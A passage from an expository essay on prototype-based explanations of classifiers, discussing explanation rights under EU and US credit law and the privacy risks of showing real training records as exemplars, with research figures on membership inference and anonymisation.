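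A loan officer also generalises, and may share a prejudice found in the classifier's data. Being willing to reconsider a judgement doesn't excuse the original judgement. Beeghly argues this using the example of Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose staff refused in 1965 to serve anyone who looked queer. The staff would have wronged those customers even if they had been open to changing their minds later. Similarly, an appeal can correct a bad refusal of credit, but it doesn't justify the refusal.

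### Three different complaints

The debate so far concerns how the lender decides. Maya may also object to what the lender tells her, and the two objections are easy to confuse.

| How the lender decided | What it tells Maya | Complaint | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It compared her with Tom | Only that it refused the loan | The decision rests on resemblance | A better basis for the decision |
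| It compared her with Tom | "You resemble Tom" | The explanation reveals that the decision rests on resemblance | A better basis for the decision |
| It weighed her income against her debts | "You resemble Tom" | The explanation suggests resemblance when the model works otherwise | An accurate explanation |

If the decision rests on resemblance, Maya has the same grounds for complaint whether or not she knows about Tom. Learning about him may offend her, but it also shows her what to challenge. A lender that stopped mentioning Tom might receive fewer complaints without treating anyone better. The explanation can still be faulty, for example if it shows only Tom when several other prototypes also counted against her.

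If the model does not decide by resemblance, its decision may be sound. Perhaps Maya's debts really are too high, and a separate program picked Tom afterwards as an illustration. She might then spend her appeal proving that she is nothing like him, which could not change the result. She would also have no reason to mention that she had just paid off one of the debts.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

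Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

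A lender can't avoid these rules by buying a score from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 EU Court of Justice ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Under Article 15, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found her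 not creditworthy.

The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step in detail. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

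The judgment doesn't cover explanations by similar cases, so applying it to Maya is an inference. Telling her "You resemble Tom" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't identify the data behind the match. If the lender uses a prototype classifier, it could add the facts it compared and the changes that would have led it to accept her. If a separate program picked Tom after the decision, the explanation should fail however much he and Maya have in common, because the comparison was not part of the procedure actually applied.

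A prototype classifier can make such changes easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the lender has a suitable prototype at a score of 2 and an unsuitable one at 6, so it accepts anyone who scores below 4. The lender can accurately tell an applicant who scores 5 that a score of 3 would have been enough. It can tell the ten suitable applicants who score 8 the same thing, but they would have repaid at their actual scores. This explanation might well satisfy the court, yet the applicants would not learn from it that the classifier has no prototype for people like them.

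Showing Maya details of Tom's case could also infringe his rights. If the lender believes it would, then under the judgment the lender must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs Maya's interests against Tom's.

### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to certain high-risk systems, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

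*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), an Austrian legal opinion, lists credit scoring among the systems covered by Article 86. The only insurance it lists is health and life insurance, so Sarah's car insurance seems to fall outside the article. Wendehorst and Dorffner read Article 86 as somewhat broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. They think it covers, in principle, any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision, so it can still apply when a loan officer makes the final choice.

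The date when Article 86 starts to apply to Maya's lender is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. But *Article 113*, as revised by amendments published in July 2026, delays the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. A lender could dispute this, because the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

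If Article 86 applies, "you resemble Tom" would probably be insufficient, because it explains neither the program's role nor which facts about Maya mattered. If an officer refused the loan after the program displayed Tom's case, that case could be one of the main elements of the decision. The lender would then have to tell Maya about the comparison and how the program contributed to the decision. According to the Act's preamble, an explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a bare resemblance gives Maya very little to contest.

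In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state their reasons when they refuse a loan, as Binns and colleagues note, and the reasons must be specific. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. "You resemble a past defaulter" could describe applicants with quite different problems, so it probably isn't specific enough, though this too is an inference. "Your debts are too high for your income" is specific, but the lender can honestly give that reason only if Maya's debts made her similar to Tom. It could check this by rerunning her application with smaller debts.

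## What an exemplar reveals about the person it depicts

When the lender explains Maya's refusal by showing her Tom's record, it also tells her about Tom. If she is his colleague or neighbour, she may recognise him from his age, postcode, occupation and income, even without his name, and learn that he defaulted on a loan. Tom gains nothing from the explanation and may never find out that the lender gave it.

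An exemplar can harm the person it depicts even if the viewer already knows everything in it. Someone who has a copy of Tom's chest X-ray and sees it among the exemplars of a cancer clinic's classifier learns that Tom was a patient there. In computer science, membership inference means working out whether a model learned from a particular person's data.

In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out that someone can also share, intercept or steal an explanation after its owner receives it. A lender's limit on how many explanations each applicant can request does not protect Tom once Maya has forwarded her letter.

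### What each design exposes

An exemplar reveals the most about a person when it shows their whole record. The EEG classifier that Barnett and colleagues tested, for example, shows a real patient's recording beside the new one. Removing the patient's name may not be enough to protect their identity, even when the data look anonymous. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, cite research that re-identified patients from chest X-rays and brain scans.

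A patch reveals less than the whole photograph if the program crops it. If the program instead draws a rectangle around the patch on the full photograph, as ProtoPNet can, the reader still sees the whole picture. Even a cropped patch can contain a tattoo, a scar or a printed label. Some of PIP-Net's X-ray prototypes showed text from the corner of the image, and in another collection that text might include a name.

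Text classifiers such as ProtoTEx display whole training sentences. This is harmless when the sentences come from published news articles, but a sentence from a medical note or a complaint to an employer may describe something that happened to only one person, and so identify them. Cropping the sentence does little to help, because the identifying words may be the ones that produced the match.

After projection, a prototype's numbers come from one real case, even if a reader can learn nothing by looking at them. Anyone who has the original photograph and access to the network's scores can run the photograph through the network and find a patch at distance zero from the prototype. This confirms both that the prototype came from that photograph and that the person was in the training data.

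### Explanations that return training records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how much people can learn from explanations that consist of training records. The explanations showed the records that most influenced a decision, meaning those whose removal from training would most change the model's error on that case. The models were simple statistical classifiers, not prototype networks.

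When someone asked about a case in the training data, the explanation often included that case. The middle columns of the table show how often this happened when each explanation contained one, five or ten records. The last column shows how much of the training data an attacker could recover by asking about many cases.

| Training data | Records | One shown (%) | Five shown (%) | Ten shown (%) | Recovered (%) |
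|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 99.4 |
| People's incomes | 2,000 | 10 | 21 | 28 | 4.6 |
| Hospital patients | 2,000 | 33 | 63 | 75 | 4.0 |

Most membership inference attacks give only a probability that a record was in the training data, but here the attacker can be certain because the explanation contains the record itself. The attack recovered nearly all the photographs but few of the people's records, though the 4% it recovered from the hospital data still covers about 80 patients. The difference arose mainly because the number of features limits how many records the attack can find, and the model used 2,048 numbers to describe each photograph but little more than 100 to describe each person.

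Unusual cases were often more exposed. Birds made up only 0.6% of the animal photographs, but when five records were shown, 84% of the bird photographs appeared in their own explanations, compared with 24% of all photographs. Among the hospital patients, the figure was 100% for children under ten and 63% overall, although a sample of 2,000 would contain only about four such children. An unusual record may have a lot of influence because it is the only one from which the model can learn that pattern, whereas removing one of many similar records changes little.

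But belonging to a small group did not always increase the risk. People under 20 made up 5% of the income data, and only 1% of them appeared in their own explanations, compared with 21% of people overall. Almost none of them had a high income, so the model could predict their incomes easily and no single record mattered much. Black people were also less exposed than average in the income data, but slightly more exposed in the hospital data. The risk depends on how hard a person is to predict from other people's records, and people in minorities are often, but not always, harder to predict.

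These percentages don't carry over directly to prototype networks. An influence-based explanation can draw on any training record, so new questions can keep revealing new people. A prototype network shows everyone the same exemplars, so the people in them appear repeatedly, but further questions won't reveal anyone else. Most prototype methods also look for typical cases, while influence-based explanations favour unusual ones. MMD-critic's criticisms are an exception because they are deliberately untypical.

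### Measurements on prototypes

Few researchers have measured these risks for prototypes. Oksuz and colleagues do not include prototype networks in their list of explanation types. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 post-hoc methods, including ProtoDash, for membership inference on images of objects and traffic signs. Changing the methods' settings or adding noise to their results reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% across the methods, but those figures don't show how much ProtoDash reveals about a person.

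*BrainRiem* (2026) presents a system that lets hospitals share learned prototypes of brain activity instead of patients' records. Its test used data from a site with 184 participants.

| What the attacker sees | People correctly identified (%) | Member ranked above non-member (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw brain-connectivity records | 100 | 99 |
| Learned prototypes | 3.8 | 53 |
| Random guessing | 1.3 | 50 |

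The prototypes revealed little under these two attacks, but a stronger attack might extract more. The prototypes are also learned summaries, not copies of real patients, so the result is not evidence about networks that project their prototypes onto individual cases.

The same caution applies to studies of federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared classifier without pooling their data. Some of these systems exchange prototypes. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) tried to rebuild images from such prototypes and got only shapeless noise. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) also failed to recover useful images, partly because each prototype was an average of many images, which hides their individual details. In *PROTEAN* (2025), which detects attacks on computer networks,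 the attacker could reconstruct only the average profile of a class.

Even a prototype that averages several cases might help someone infer whether a particular case was in the training data (membership inference). *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that assumes training cases lie closer to their class prototype than other cases do. ProtoPNet's cluster cost encourages this closeness.

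### Blurred, averaged and synthetic patients

In *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021) compared ways to disguise a patient in an exemplar while keeping the disease visible. They used photographs of the iris, some from patients with glaucoma. One neural network tried to recognise the patient in each altered image, and another tried to detect glaucoma. The third column of the table covers other patients whose images were used to make the altered one. F1 is the same measure as for ProtoTEx, and higher is better.

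| Exemplar | Original patient recognised (%) | Other patient recognised (%) | F1 for glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0 | – | 0.88 |
| Slightly blurred | 69.4 | – | 0.88 |
| Heavily blurred | 19.4 | – | 0.33 |
| Average of 3 patients | 7.1 | 22.9 | 0.62 |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9 | 15.3 | 0.33 |
| Another patient's identity, same diagnosis | 1.8 | 78.4 | 0.76 |
| Average of 6 such replacements | 2.6 | 14.4 | 0.79 |

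Heavy blurring still left one patient in five recognisable and destroyed most of the evidence of disease. Averaging images of 12 patients hid the original patient much better but lost just as much of that evidence. Accuracy alone would not show this loss. The glaucoma network classified 77% of the averaged images correctly, but a program that always answered "no glaucoma" would do about as well, because only about 24% of the photographs in the collection show glaucoma.

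Replacing the patient's identity with another patient's kept more of the evidence, but it exposed the other patient instead, whom the network recognised 78% of the time. Averaging several replacements gave the best compromise. Montenegro and colleagues still considered this inadequate for such sensitive data, partly because averaging loses the exact signs of disease in the original image.

Two years later, Montenegro and Cardoso used a network that separates an image into features that identify the patient, features of the disease and everything else, then replaces the identifying features with a synthetic identity. On the iris photographs, recognition of the original patient fell to 0.6%, and the disease network was right 90.3% of the time, about as often as on unaltered images.

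The recognition network matched 77% of unaltered chest X-rays to the right patient, but only 11% of altered ones. It also mistook 14% of unaltered X-rays for a different patient's, so 11% is no more than its usual rate of false matches. Faces were harder to disguise. The network matched 15% of altered faces to the right person, but mistook only 2% of unaltered faces for someone else's.

In both studies, a classifier judged whether the disease was still visible. An altered image can keep its label but show different signs of the disease than the patient had, which matters to a doctor who wants to compare the details.

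Invented records can also leak private information. One example is a counterfactual, an altered version of a person's record that would have received a different decision. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks designed for synthetic data could use counterfactuals to infer who was in the training data.

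If the data is a table of facts, the lender could make Tom's record vaguer, giving his age as "30 to 39" and his postcode as a city. A record is k-anonymous if at least k people in the data fit it equally well. When *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) made each counterfactual fit at least two people, sensitive facts were usually safer but the explanations became much less valid. This protection is particularly weak for prototypes, because if the lender groups Tom with other defaulters to represent their class, anyone who knows he is in the group knows that he defaulted, however large the group is.

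### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a program releases. If two data sets are identical except that only one includes Tom, then for every set S of possible results, the program must satisfy P(result in S with Tom) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without Tom) + δ, and the same must hold with the two data sets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When δ is zero, including Tom can make any result at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. Programs usually meet the condition by adding random noise.

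A program that displays Tom's real record can't meet this condition in any useful way. Without Tom in the data, the probability of displaying his record is zero, unless someone else's is identical. With him in the data, the condition allows at most e^ε times that probability, which is also zero. This is why Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that real records make risky prototypes and call for synthetic ones with differential privacy.

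Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning*, offer two methods. One uses the average of each class in latent space as its prototype and adds noise with a standard deviation of

r√(2/ρ) / n

where r is the largest size allowed for any case's list of numbers, ρ is the privacy setting and n is the number of cases in the class. The noise is therefore greatest for small classes. Suppose the lender from the earlier example makes one prototype from the 90 suitable applicants who score 2 and another from the ten who score 8. With r = 10 and ρ = 0.5, which Wahdany and colleagues treat as comparable to ε = 1, the standard deviation is 0.22 points for the large group and 2 points for the small one. There is then about a 32% chance that noise moves the small group's prototype more than two points from 8. If that happens, the unsuitable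 prototype at 6 is closer to the ten applicants and the program rejects them all again.

The other method represents each private class by an image from a public collection. The program chooses the image at random but strongly favours those most similar to the class as a whole, so no single person has much effect on the choice. In tests on photographs of everyday objects, this method worked better than noisy averages under strict privacy settings but worse under looser ones. Both methods were more accurate on the smallest classes than the other private methods tested, though privacy still reduced accuracy more for small classes than for large ones.

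### Why altering the exemplar weakens the explanation

Projection lets a reader confirm that a prototype is a real case. If a lender or hospital alters the exemplar, the reader can no longer fully confirm this.

A hospital can keep the real prototype in the classifier and change only the picture it displays. The decisions stay the same, but the explanation becomes less faithful, because the network never compared the new patient with the person on the screen. The hospital could run the altered picture through the network and report its distance from the prototype to show readers how much the alteration changed. The real patient's data would still be in the model, where someone with access might find it.

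Alternatively, the hospital can use the altered picture, or a public one, as the prototype. The explanation is then faithful because the network compares new cases with the same picture the reader sees. But this changes the classifier, so the hospital must test its accuracy again. If the prototype is a synthetic scan, the reader also loses the evidence that a real patient with that scan had the disease, and sees only what the network treats as typical.

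Consent is the only protection that keeps the exemplar both real and unaltered. With Gadekar's approved list, a program could select exemplars only from people who have agreed. They would need to understand that allowing a hospital to train a classifier on a scan is different from allowing it to show that scan to strangers as a typical case of a disease. Similarly, someone who posted a portrait online has not agreed to represent people who default on loans. Volunteers may also differ from everyone else, and if one withdraws, the developer has to replace the prototype and check which decisions change.

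A developer can also limit who sees the real cases. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check them while applicants see altered versions. Applicants would then have to trust the auditor, as they would have to trust the authority or court that examines information a company can't disclose to them under the European rule.

### The cost to small groups

Adding a prototype for the ten suitable applicants at 8 corrects the lender's errors, but if the prototype is a real person, the lender has to display one of the ten. Each of them has a 10% chance of being chosen, compared with about 1% for each of the 90 applicants at 2. If the lender wanted five exemplars from each group, it would display half of the small group and fewer than 6% of the large one. People in the small group are also easier to recognise, because anyone who knows that the person shown is one of ten needs only a few more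 facts to work out which.

Shokri and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which minorities either are more likely to have their data revealed or receive worse explanations. Relying on consent can make this dilemma harder to avoid, because only two or three people in a group of ten may volunteer, and they may not resemble the rest.

The classifier needs a prototype near these ten people, but the lender doesn't have to show applicants one of them. It could store their average and describe that instead, which would correct the decisions without singling anyone out. Even an average can reveal a person when the group is this small. Anyone who knew the exact average income and nine of the incomes could calculate the tenth. Adding noise to the average would prevent this, but with only ten people it could also move the prototype far enough for the lender to reject them all.
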